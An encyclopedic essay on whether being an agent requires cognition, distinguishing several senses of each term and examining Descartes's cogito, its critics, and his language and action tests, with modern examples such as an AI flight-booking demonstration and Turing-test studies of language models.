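# Does Being an Agent Require Cognition?

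## What "agent" and "cognition" mean in this question

An agent is something that can act, as opposed to something to which things merely happen. Cognition, in the broad sense, covers the processes that acquire, store and use information to guide behaviour. Philosophers have usually linked the two, because people act on what they think and want. But biologists, lawyers and computer scientists also apply the word "agent" to things such as bacteria, companies and software, many of which either do not think or do so only in a disputed sense. Whether agency requires cognition depends a good deal on what the two words mean, and people who disagree are often using them differently.

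A recent purchase shows the difficulty. On 12 November 2026, four companies announced that a program had bought an airline ticket for a customer. According to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, Booked AI's program searched for the flight, booked and paid for it, and had the ticket issued within one conversation. The customer approved the booking and the amount before payment, and a Mastercard check would have stopped the payment if the details had not matched that approval. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes the transaction as a demonstration, not a public launch.

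The program may have acted, or the customer may merely have used it, as one uses a web form. The program carried out the steps between the request and the ticket, which suggests that it acted, but the customer set the goal and had to consent before any money could move. The day before, United Airlines had banned "AI Agents" from booking its flights. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the contract wording, which covers any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a passenger, whether or not somebody supervises or approves what it does, so the customer's consent would not exempt the program. Although United counts such a program as an agent, it also argued that a program checking in for a passenger could break federal rules, because travellers must verify in person that their luggage holds no banned substances,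 as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports.

### Five senses of "agent"

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change in something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that agents in this sense are virtually everywhere, because things that interact change each other. Bleach is a cleaning agent, and frost is an agent of erosion. The booking program is an agent in this sense because it changed the airline's records, but so is the power supply of the computer it ran on.

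A functional agent takes in information, selects its behaviour and adjusts that behaviour towards a goal, so merely causing things is not enough. It can be made of anything and need not have a mind. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades functional agency on three scales: how a system generates its actions, how it models their outcomes, and how it adapts. The scale for outcomes runs from noticing correlations, through predicting the effects of interventions, to working out what would have happened had things been different. The paper concedes that AI research sets much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings.

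Philosophers have mostly used "agent" in the narrower sense of an intentional agent, which can act because of what it believes, desires or intends. A driver who brakes because she sees a cyclist and does not want to hit him is acting. If a spasm pushes her foot onto the pedal, the car still stops, but she has not acted. According to the standard theory of action, what makes something an action is that such mental states cause it in the right way. Some writers on AI deliberately leave this condition out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), for example, does not require that an agent have mental states analogous to those of humans.

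Moral agency requires still more. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for its actions. A cat that jumps onto the counter to get a fish is plausibly an intentional agent, but nobody thinks it is guilty of theft. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also distinguish moral agency from basic and autonomous agency. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a newborn baby is the usual example of a moral patient that is not yet a moral agent.

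Finally, an agent can be a representative, such as a travel agent, lawyer or broker, who acts on behalf of a principal. Here the legal question is mostly whose act it was. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable human principals. It relies on existing doctrines, such as the rule that an employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. This sense is also the closest to Booked AI's ambitions, since its founder told The Paypers that the company wants to replicate a human travel agent from search to ticketing. It also makes the choice between acting and being a mere instrument less sharp, because a lawyer still acts when a client uses them.

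### The textbook definition in artificial intelligence

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reminds software engineers that agency "means something rather different in philosophy and ethics" from what it means in their own field, where the standard definition is very broad. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, call an agent anything "that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators, the parts a system uses to change its surroundings. A robot perceives through cameras and acts through motors. Software receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying things, writing files and sending packets.

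Russell and Norvig describe what an agent does by a function, which Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, writes as

$$f : P^{*} \to A$$

A percept is whatever the agent takes in at a given instant. $P^{*}$ is the set of possible histories of percepts, $A$ is the set of actions, and $f$ assigns an action to each history. The textbook's toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise, it moves to the other square. The booking program can be described in the same way, although nobody could write out the full table of histories and actions, because each history would contain everything the customer had typed and every reply from the airline's systems.

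The agent function is separate from the agent program, the concrete implementation that produces the behaviour. One machine might look up each action in a stored table while another works it out by reasoning, but if they give the same action for every history, they have the same agent function. The definition therefore leaves open what happens inside the agent, which is what someone asking about cognition wants to know.

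The word "viewed" also matters, because Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Gini (2019) points out in *Introduction to Intelligent Agents* that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. The booking program is an agent by this standard too, but calling it one is no evidence that it has a mind.

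Writers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, count a heater's thermostat as one. They write that it has embedded preferences, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, although it arguably does not know that these are its preferences, and that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) calls thermostats and cells "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense, and reserves "agent" for systems that use a model to deliberate. The disagreement is over which concept of an agent is worth having, not over what a thermostat does, and the 2025 paper allows that different fields may need different concepts.

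### Four senses of "cognition"

In its least demanding sense, cognition is information processing. A system picks up information, keeps some of it and uses it to guide its behaviour. A simple thermostat is a borderline case even in this sense, because it responds to the temperature without keeping a record of it.

Representation is a stronger notion. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. If a booking program stores a fare of $400 and the airline then raises the price, the stored figure is wrong. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, links representation in this sense to degrees of agency. On his account, systems become more agentive as they get better mechanisms for representing goals and calculating how to reach them, and as their representations become more consistent and their behaviour more unified in purpose.

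Beliefs and desires are usually taken to be representations, but they also have a particular role in reasoning. Someone who wants to be in Lisbon by noon, and believes that only the early flight arrives in time, can combine the two and conclude that she should take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses this capacity to use the contents of one's attitudes as premises. An animal might represent where its nest is but be unable to combine that representation with anything else it registers. On this demanding view, it would have a representation but no belief. Desires raise a similar problem, because a drive, which needs no representational content, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour just as well.

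The last sense is conscious thought, and "conscious" is ambiguous. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with the pain of a toothache. It is access conscious if its information is available for reasoning and report, as when someone with a toothache tells a dentist which tooth hurts and decides to cancel lunch. The two normally occur together in people, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other, but they might not occur together in software. The fare that the booking program found was available to its later steps and to the customer who asked, which resembles access consciousness but gives no reason to think the program felt anything.

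*Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) makes a related division within agency, between how an agent functions and how acting feels to it. Observers can study how an agent functions from outside, with help from functional theories of consciousness. According to the paper, studying how acting feels requires a theory of phenomenal consciousness, unless the agent is willing to report on it. That exception is doubtful for a program trained on human writing, which can produce such a report whether or not it feels anything.

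### Sebo's three levels

Some philosophers distinguish several kinds of agency instead of giving a single verdict on what counts as an agent. Jeff Sebo of New York University proposed three levels in a talk on 22 May 2026, which Facal (2026) summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent can represent the world and pursue the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency, which Sebo associates most closely with adult humans, adds reflection on one's own beliefs and desires and the capacity to revise them in the light of reasons. In *Agency and Moral Status* (2017), he drew a simpler distinction between perceptual agency, which he thought many animals have, and propositional agency.

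"Rational" means something different in Sebo than in the AI textbooks. For Russell and Norvig, a rational agent always selects the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. Under suitable assumptions, their vacuum cleaner in a two-square world is perfectly rational, but it falls well short of Sebo's third level because it doesn't reflect on anything.

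Sebo's levels also help answer the suspicion that the booking program is only an instrument. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, who spoke on the same panel, holds that agency involves pursuing one's own ends, whereas an AI system gets its goals from outside. Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by their biology and upbringing. His comparison is reasonable, since few people chose to want food or approval, but most adults can examine a want they did not choose and sometimes give it up. That capacity belongs to Sebo's rational level, so an externally assigned goal does not by itself rule out agency at the minimal level. Longin would go further and treat agency as a matter of degree, on the grounds that accounts based on mental states and very inclusive accounts both miss differences between systems.

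### What "requires" claims

With the senses apart, the thesis that agency requires cognition becomes a schema with two blanks:

> Nothing is an agent of kind K without cognition of kind C.

Five senses of "agent" and four of "cognition" give twenty versions of the claim that agency requires cognition, and several are not worth arguing about. If "agent" means an intentional agent and "cognition" means having beliefs and desires, the claim is trivially true, because acting on beliefs and desires is what makes an agent intentional, and no discovery about bacteria or software could overturn it. If "agent" means a causal agent, the claim is false in every sense of "cognition", because bleach is a causal agent and has no cognition of any kind.

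If K is still intentional agency but C is phenomenal consciousness, the claim is that acting intentionally requires experience. Wilcox (2020) defends a version of this claim in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*. He argues that the capacities required for intentional action entail sentience, the capacity to have feelings. A functionalist, who thinks a state is a belief because of the role it plays, can reply that a being might have all the right states and feel nothing. The same dispute arises over moral agency. Patricia Gautrin, whose talk Facal also summarises, illustrated it with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experience. If agency requires experience, the zombie is not an agent, and even a very sophisticated AI system may be excluded for the same reason.

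It is a mistake to establish the trivial claim and then rely on the contested one. An example is the argument "Agents have beliefs; the booking program is an agent; therefore it has beliefs." Both premises are plausible only if "agent" means intentional agent in the first and functional agent in the second, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. The mistake can also run in reverse. A lawyer who argued that the program is exempt from United's ban on agents because it has no beliefs would fail, since United's definition doesn't mention beliefs.

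"Requires" means that cognition is necessary for agency, not that it is sufficient. A weather model that processes information but pursues no goal is therefore not a counterexample. Only an agent of kind K that lacks cognition of kind C would refute the thesis. Judging by its title, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives only a necessary condition, so failing it would count against a system being an agent, but passing it would leave the matter open. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He argues that a capacity he calls meta-reflective is both necessary and sufficient for the commitments to norms that can make an AI system accountable.

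Even people who accept the same requirement can draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone convinced that bacteria are agents will infer that bacteria have cognition, and someone convinced that they have none will infer that they are not agents. The schema cannot settle which of them is right. That takes independent grounds for calling something an agent, or for crediting it with cognition, and four cases test those grounds in different places:

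- A thermostat switches a heater on and off to hold a room near a set temperature, with almost nothing going on inside it.
- A bacterium moves towards food and away from harmful chemicals without a nervous system.
- A company signs contracts and answers for damage, though the only brains in it belong to its staff.
- A flight-booking program buys a ticket for a customer who has approved the purchase.

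## What "I think, therefore I am" proves about acting

In "I think, therefore I am", René Descartes identified thinking as the one activity that people cannot doubt they are doing while they do it. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, from the Latin for "I think". It does not by itself show that agency requires cognition, because Descartes was asking what he could know for certain, not what makes something an action. Any conclusion about bacteria, companies or software would need further premises.

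### The argument of the Second Meditation

Descartes first published "I think, therefore I am" in French in 1637. In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* of 1641, he words the conclusion as "I am, I exist". He is looking for something he cannot doubt, so he treats anything he can doubt at all as false. His senses have misled him before, and he has seen things in dreams that were not there. He then supposes that an immensely powerful deceiver is tricking him about everything, including the sky, the earth and his own body.

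The one belief that survives this is that he exists. If the deceiver is deceiving him, he must exist to be deceived, and if he has persuaded himself that there is nothing in the world, he existed while he did so. "I exist" is therefore true whenever he thinks it. This proves his existence only for the time he is thinking, and it doesn't assure him that anybody else exists.

Descartes next asks what he is, and goes through the powers that people used to attribute to the soul. Eating and walking both need a body, and he is supposing that he has none. Perception also needs a body, and he has often dreamed that he was perceiving things. Only thinking is left, so he concludes that he is, "precisely speaking, only a thinking thing". He had therefore ruled out walking before any critic brought it up.

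Descartes used "thinking" broadly. In his reply to objections from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, he counts understanding, willing, imagining and having sensory perceptions as acts of thought, and treats consciousness as what they have in common (Hobbes, Descartes and Arnauld, *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2006). The cogito therefore concerns cognition in the sense of conscious thought. A thermostat that processes information without being conscious does not think in Descartes's sense, and the cogito does not settle whether it acts.

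### Gassendi's objection

The philosopher Pierre Gassendi thought Descartes had gone to unnecessary trouble to prove that he existed. In another part of Bennett's version, Gassendi and Descartes's *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), Gassendi says that Descartes could have inferred his existence from any of his other actions, because everyone can see that "whatever acts exists". By this reasoning, "I walk, therefore I am" would work just as well.

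Gassendi is right about the logic, since nobody can walk or think without existing. Descartes's answer concerns the premise. He says that thinking is the only one of his actions of which he is completely certain, and he specifies that he means metaphysical certainty, the kind that would survive even the deceiver. A man asleep in bed can seem to himself to be walking. He can't be certain that he is walking, but he can be certain that he seems to be, and this awareness is a thought. In the Cambridge translation of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1996), Descartes writes, "The inference is certain only if applied to this awareness". The man can therefore infer with certainty that a mind exists which thinks it is walking, but not that a walking body exists.

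The disagreement is easier to see in notation. Let $i$ be the person doing the reasoning, and let $Ti$, $Wi$ and $Ei$ mean that this person thinks, walks and exists. $C(p)$ means that the person is metaphysically certain that $p$. The cogito then has the form

$$C(Ti), \quad C(Ti \to Ei) \;\vdash\; C(Ei)$$

where $\vdash$ means that what stands on the right follows from what stands on the left. Gassendi can match the second premise, since $C(Wi \to Ei)$ is equally true. He can't match the first, because $C(Wi)$ is false for anyone who might be dreaming. If he falls back on the premise "it seems to me that I am walking", he has a certainty, but only because seeming to walk is a case of thinking.

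So Descartes is right about certainty, but that has little to do with agency. He himself told Gassendi that it would be foolish to distrust the senses when making practical plans. A woman crossing a field has excellent reason to believe that she is walking, and from this she may infer that she exists. If she doubted everything, the first belief she could recover would be that she is thinking, but that doesn't make thinking a condition of walking. Sleepwalkers, for example, cross rooms without being aware of it.

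In *AMBULO!* (Latin for "I walk"), the philosopher David Woodruff Smith sees Descartes's reply as an early step towards a phenomenology of action, the study of what acting is like for the one who acts. That description is fair, since Descartes's word for the awareness of walking is *conscientia*. But a theory of how people experience their own actions covers only agents who have experiences, so it can't show that all agents have them.

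### Hintikka's performance

If "I walk, therefore I am" is as valid as "I think, therefore I am", one may wonder whether the cogito is an inference. Hintikka asks in the subtitle of *Cogito, ergo sum* (2021), the Portuguese translation of a 1962 paper, whether it is an inference or a performance. He doubts that it is an inference, partly because standard predicate logic assumes that every name refers to something that exists. Once the thinker has a name, "the thinker exists" follows from any premise, even "the thinker is not thinking". The premise about thinking is therefore unnecessary, because using the name already assumes the existence that Descartes wanted to prove.

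Hintikka examined what happens when someone tries to deny their own existence. The sentence "I do not exist" contains no contradiction, and a friend who says that Descartes does not exist is merely mistaken. But when Descartes tries to think that he himself does not exist, his attempt shows that he does. Hintikka called such a claim existentially inconsistent for the person who makes it. On his reading, thinkers become certain that they exist by carrying out the thought, so the certainty belongs only to the person thinking and has to be renewed each time. This also explains how thinking differs from walking. Walking makes "I do not exist" false too, but people can walk without considering whether they exist, and then walking does not make them certain that they do.

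Critics objected that Hintikka's reading makes "I think" superfluous, because "I do not exist" defeats itself without it. Hintikka can reply that somebody still has to do the thinking, even if no premise reports it. In a second paper, published in 1963, he allowed that the cogito could be both an inference and a performance. A performance is an act, so on this reading the cogito does involve acting. But the act is one of thought, chosen because it settles a question about existence, and Hintikka's analysis gives no reason to suppose that all other acts resemble it.

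### Hobbes on the thinking thing

Hobbes accepted "I think, therefore I am", but he objected when Descartes went on to call himself a mind, an intelligence or an intellect. Hobbes compared this to saying "I am walking, therefore I am a walk". The thing that thinks is different from its thinking, just as the thing that walks is different from its walking. Descartes had not ruled out that the thinker was a body. Hobbes then argued that it must be one, since he thought we can understand the subject of an act only as something material.

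Descartes replied that by "intellect" he had meant the thing that has the capacity to think, not the capacity itself. He agreed that every act needs a subject, but denied that the subject has to be a body. This is enough to answer Hobbes's stronger claim, that the thinker must be a body, for which Hobbes had offered little support. Descartes accepted the weaker claim, that the thinker *may* be a body, for the time being, and said that he had left the question open until the Sixth Meditation. He was less careful in a letter of 1640 about a similar argument in Augustine, where he wrote that he used his own argument to show that the thinking "I" is an immaterial substance.

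Gassendi pointed to the same weakness by suggesting that the soul might be a very thin vapour spread through the body. Descartes answered that he could suppose there were no bodies at all, and so no vapours, and still recognise himself as a thinking thing. This shows that he can know he thinks without knowing anything about bodies, but not that he isn't a body himself. A child can be sure that there is water in a glass and doubt that there is any hydrogen in it, even though water contains hydrogen.

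Hobbes and Descartes agreed that every act has a subject, so where there is jumping, there is a jumper. This principle matters more for agency than their dispute does, and it leaves open what the subject is made of. Descartes wrote of "corporeal acts" whose subject is a body, but the phrase is weak evidence that he recognised agents without minds, because his examples include size and shape, which are not things a body does. He did think that a human mind causes some of the body's movements, and Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia later asked him how an immaterial thing could do that.

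### Lichtenberg and the agent of thinking

The German physicist and aphorist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought that even "I am thinking" claimed too much. He wrote that we should say "it is thinking" (*es denkt*), as we say "it is lightning" (*es blitzt*) (quoted in Mengaldo, 2017). The *es* in *es blitzt* refers to nothing in particular. Lichtenberg added that we need to assume the "I" for practical purposes.

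According to Gomes (2026), in *Précis of The Practical Self*, Lichtenberg asks what entitles people to regard themselves as the *agents* of their thinking. Some thoughts strike like lightning, and the thinker passively receives them. Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, likewise takes him to be saying that people are often the passive subject or medium of their thoughts. Examples include a tune that will not go away and a name that comes back an hour after one has stopped trying to remember it. Both of these recent interpreters disagree with the many readers who have taken Lichtenberg to mean that there could be thoughts without a thinker.

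Hennig argues that the cogito survives this criticism, because Descartes never claimed to be active in all his thoughts. That seems correct. Someone with a tune in her head can be as sure that she exists as someone working out a proof. But if passive thoughts are enough, the cogito doesn't establish that the thinker is an agent even in her own mind. "She thinks, therefore she acts" is a separate claim, and the tune is a counterexample to it. Gassendi denied only that thinking was the best premise. This problem is more serious for anyone who wants to derive a theory of agency from the cogito, because the premise can be true of someone who is doing nothing.

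The doubter of the *Meditations* withholds his assent deliberately. Gomes agrees that giving and withholding assent are things people do, but he denies that experience or argument can put them in a position to know it. He thinks their grounds for accepting it are practical. People who reflect on their own view of the world have to try to settle whether it is right, and they can't seriously try unless they take settling it to be up to them. They must therefore accept that they are the agents of their thinking. Gomes, following Kant, calls this kind of acceptance faith.

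O'Brien (2026), in *The Practical Self, and Practical Experience*, replies that anyone who sets herself the task of settling a question is already acting as the agent of her thinking. Gomes's argument needs the assumption that people set themselves such tasks, but if he may assume that, he doesn't need faith. She then extends Lichtenberg's doubt to walking. Perhaps one should say only "it is walking", not "I am walking". O'Brien thinks that experience can answer this doubt, because walking feels quite different from having one's legs jerk in a spasm. She also sides with Gassendi in holding that someone who understands what walking is, and consciously experiences it, must know that she is the one doing it.

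Her answer fails Descartes's standard, since a dream of walking could include the feeling of doing it. It is still a good answer by the standard of ordinary knowledge, and most people would accept that feeling as enough evidence that they were walking. Either way, it applies only to agents that experience their own activity.

### Maine de Biran's willed effort

The French philosopher Maine de Biran (1766–1824) tried to make agency part of the starting point. For him, the most basic fact of self-knowledge is willed effort. When a man tries to lift his arm, he is aware of both his trying and his body's resistance, and so he discovers himself as a cause. In short, "I will, therefore I am". This version answers Lichtenberg better than Descartes's does, because an effort doesn't merely happen to the person who makes it.

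Suppose, though, that a woman's arm is numb and someone is holding it down. With her eyes shut, she might try to raise it and believe she had succeeded, even though it never moved. A deceiver could presumably fake the feeling of resistance too. If Biran's premise includes the resisting body, it is open to the same doubts as Gassendi's walk. If it covers only the trying, it escapes those doubts, but Descartes had already counted willing as a kind of thinking, so Biran's argument becomes a special case of Descartes's. Biran's argument is more convincing as a description of what it is like to be a human agent than as the discovery of a new certainty. It also doesn't apply to a being that never feels effort, whether or not that being acts.

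### Three inferences

The cogito can seem to support three general claims about thinking and acting. Let $Tx$ mean that $x$ thinks, $Ex$ that $x$ exists, $Ax$ that $x$ acts, and $Kx$ that $x$ knows, by thinking, that it is acting.

1. Whoever thinks exists: $\forall x\,(Tx \to Ex)$.
2. Whoever acts knows it by thinking: $\forall x\,(Ax \to Kx)$.
3. Whatever does not think is no agent: $\forall x\,(\neg Tx \to \neg Ax)$.

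The cogito supports only the first of these. Descartes established it only in his own case, and he denied deducing his existence from a general rule about thinkers. But every reader can repeat the exercise, and even Hobbes granted that something that thinks is not nothing.

Claims 2 and 3 don't follow from claim 1, as an imaginary world containing only a philosopher and a bacterium shows. The philosopher thinks, acts and knows that she acts. The bacterium swims towards food without thinking, and for the sake of argument its swimming counts as an action. Everything that thinks in this world exists, so claim 1 is true, but the bacterium makes claims 2 and 3 false. A person could therefore accept the cogito and reject both of the other claims without contradicting herself, whether or not real bacteria act.

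Claim 2 needs the extra premise that whatever acts is aware of acting. Descartes's reply to Gassendi supplies the rest, since it treats awareness of one's actions as thought. The premise is doubtful even for people. A driver deep in conversation changes gear and a moment later could not say whether she had done so. Replying that she would have known if someone had asked her at the time weakens the premise, which then requires only that she could have become aware of it. O'Brien discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people know what they are doing in a practical way, without observing themselves. If Anscombe is right, her view supports the premise for intentional agency, but a biologist who calls a bacterium an agent has no reason to extend the premise to everything that acts.

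Claim 3 needs the premise that acting requires willing. Since Descartes held that willing is a kind of thinking, the argument then goes through, with $Vx$ for "$x$ wills":

$$\forall x\,(Ax \to Vx), \quad \forall x\,(Vx \to Tx) \;\vdash\; \forall x\,(\neg Tx \to \neg Ax)$$

This argument is valid, and anyone who uses "action" to mean willed action will find both premises obvious. But the two sides disagree about whether the first premise holds for minimal agency, which requires no mental states, and the cogito does not help decide this.

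Another route to claim 3 starts from an aside in the Second Meditation. Descartes says there that perhaps, if he stopped thinking entirely, he would also stop existing. Gassendi's principle says that whatever acts exists, so whatever does not exist does not act. Together they give

$$\neg Ti \to \neg Ei, \quad \neg Ei \to \neg Ai \;\vdash\; \neg Ti \to \neg Ai$$

If Descartes stopped thinking, he would perhaps stop existing, and so stop acting. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but its premise is tentative and applies only to Descartes. Extending it to everything would require that whatever does not think does not exist. That reverses the cogito, which infers existence from thinking, and Descartes could not have accepted it, because he believed that stones exist and do not think.

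### A machine that prints the sentence

Suppose the flight-booking program prints "I think, therefore I am" at the bottom of a customer's ticket. By Gassendi's principle, the customer can infer that whatever printed the ticket exists. She could infer the same from any other printed text, such as "Gate closes at 10:40".

The customer can't get the premise that the program thinks from the printout. In the cogito, that premise is certain because the person relying on it is the one doing the thinking. Even if the machine were certain that it thinks, it wouldn't follow that an observer is certain of it too. And the customer doesn't know that the machine is certain of this, because a machine can print the words without any thought behind them, as a photocopier does when someone copies a page of Descartes. Hintikka's reading leads to the same result, because the performance consists in somebody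 thinking the thought, and the customer can't tell from the printout that anybody did.

The printout doesn't count against the program either. If the program did think, it could be as certain of its own existence as Descartes was of his, and the printout would look the same. Similarly, a friend who says "I think, therefore I am" over dinner has not proved to anyone else at the table that she thinks. They believe it on other grounds, such as the way she answers questions. Descartes, too, distinguished people from machines by what they say and do, not by the cogito.

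## Descartes's two tests for telling action from mechanism

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argues that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, nobody could tell it from a real monkey. But people could recognize a machine in human shape, because it could not converse and because it would sooner or later fail at something that people manage by thinking. Here Descartes connects acting with thinking, which he had not done in the cogito, by claiming that anything able to cope with the whole range of human life must be acting from knowledge.

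### The language test and the action test

Descartes could easily imagine a machine that utters words, such as one that asks what someone wants when touched in one place and cries out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he thought such a machine could not arrange words in different ways to reply aptly to whatever anyone said in its presence. He says even the dullest people can do this.

The action test concerns everything else that people do. Descartes allowed that a machine might do many things better than people, as a clock keeps time better than anyone can by guessing. It would still fail at others, and the failures would reveal that it had acted only from the arrangement of its parts. The reasoning behind both tests can be set out in steps:

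1. A machine acts only from the arrangement of its parts, and each particular action needs its own arrangement.
2. Life presents so many situations that no machine could, in practice, contain an arrangement for every one.
3. So no machine can act well in all the situations of life.
4. Whatever acts does so either from reason or only from the arrangement of its parts.
5. So whatever acts well in all the situations of life acts from reason.

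Descartes also calls reason a "universal instrument", meaning that people can use it in any situation. This explains how people succeed where machines fail, and it is why he treats a failure as a sign that reason is missing. But that inference is less secure than step 5, because people who have reason often fail at things, and a newborn baby would fail both tests.

In step 2, Descartes claims only that such a machine is "morally impossible", by which he means impossible for all practical purposes. A rough calculation shows why he found it so implausible. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ strings of ten words. If only one in a billion made sense, there would still be $10^{21}$ sentences to answer, and a machine with a one-milligram part for each would weigh a trillion tonnes.

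The weak point is step 1. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers, which makes nearly $10^{16}$ different sums, and it handles them all with one arrangement of parts. Descartes could answer that adding is a single kind of action, but replying to what people say might be one too. People have to build mechanisms to find out whether a single mechanism can be general enough to hold a conversation, and Descartes had only clocks, fountains and automata to go by.

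### Animals as machines

Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals in two letters, both in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, he rejected Montaigne's view that animals think. He pointed out that people walk and eat without thinking about what they are doing, and that someone who falls will put out her hands to protect her head even if she has resolved not to. He held that animals equal or surpass people only in actions like these, which don't require thought, and he compared swallows returning in spring to a clock striking the hour.

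He also made the language test more precise. The signs must relate to whatever topic comes up, and they must not merely express a passion such as fear, hope or joy. Parrots fail the first condition, but mad people can meet it, since their talk can relate to the topic even when it makes no sense. A magpie can learn to say "hullo" to its mistress if she always gives it a treat for doing so, but it fails the second condition because the word only expresses its hope of eating. The signs need not be spoken, and Descartes counted those that deaf people invent as language.

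His other argument in this letter is poor. He says that if animals thought as people do, they would have immortal souls, and that there is no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, including oysters and sponges. But someone can believe that dogs think and sponges don't, and thought implies an immortal soul only if Descartes's own theory of the mind is right.

In a 1649 letter to Henry More, Descartes was more cautious. He called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", but admitted that he could not prove that animals have no thoughts, since "the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts". He did not deny that they are alive, or that they have sensation in so far as it depends on a bodily organ. He thought that all their movements could have mechanical causes, but as John Cottingham points out in *Brute to the Brutes*, this does not strictly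 entail that they lack a soul. Similarly, explaining every step a computer program takes does not show that it doesn't think.

In these letters, Descartes writes of human *actions* that thought does not guide, so he did not hold that every action requires thinking. By the standard of minimal agency, a dog that tracks down food is an agent, and Descartes could agree while still insisting that it is a machine. His tests pick out only the agents that act from knowledge.

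### La Mettrie's reply

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie accepted that animals are machines and concluded that people are too. In *Man a Machine* (1747), he argued that a better organised brain and an education separate humans from apes. He proposed teaching an ape to talk by the methods that a Swiss doctor, Johann Conrad Amman, had used with deaf pupils. He also mentioned Jacques de Vaucanson, the inventor of a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck, and suggested that a talking machine should no longer seem impossible.

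La Mettrie disputed step 4, which treats reason and the arrangement of parts as alternatives. If reasoning is something a suitably arranged body does, a machine could act from both. He supported this with medical observations, such as the effects of fever, opium and hunger on people's minds. These show that thinking depends on the state of the body, but not that it is a bodily process. Descartes could accept that dependence, since he believed that mind and body affect each other. La Mettrie had no design for the talking machine, so in 1747 his claim about it was a guess, as was Descartes's.

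### Conversation with present systems

The closest modern counterpart to the language test is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 284 participants, some psychology undergraduates and the rest recruited online. In a later experiment, 205 people played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes.

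The researchers told some of the language models only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Other models also received a persona, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce 50%.

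| System | Instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | – |

With the persona, all three models passed by the usual criterion, since interrogators could not reliably pick out the human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real people it was compared with. The result also seems to hold outside English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that judges would do better than chance in Finnish, but their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine.

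But a machine passes Turing's test by being mistaken for a human, whereas Descartes's test requires apt replies, and a machine can do either without the other. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a persona and 36% without one, and it's hard to believe that slang made its replies more apt. Some interrogators correctly picked the human because that witness didn't know something. Some also judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, though its rude, evasive replies were not apt.

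The same distinction helps explain two results that look like failures by the machines. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified the human conversation in 89% of pairs, while the original interrogators did so in 55%. But GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in wording, so it detects the style of language models. It did poorly against ELIZA (59%), whose replies are the least apt of all. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, listeners judged at most 38% of any system's English responses to be human, compared with 87% of human speakers' responses. Descartes's test does not require a human-sounding voice, and he excused people who cannot speak at all.

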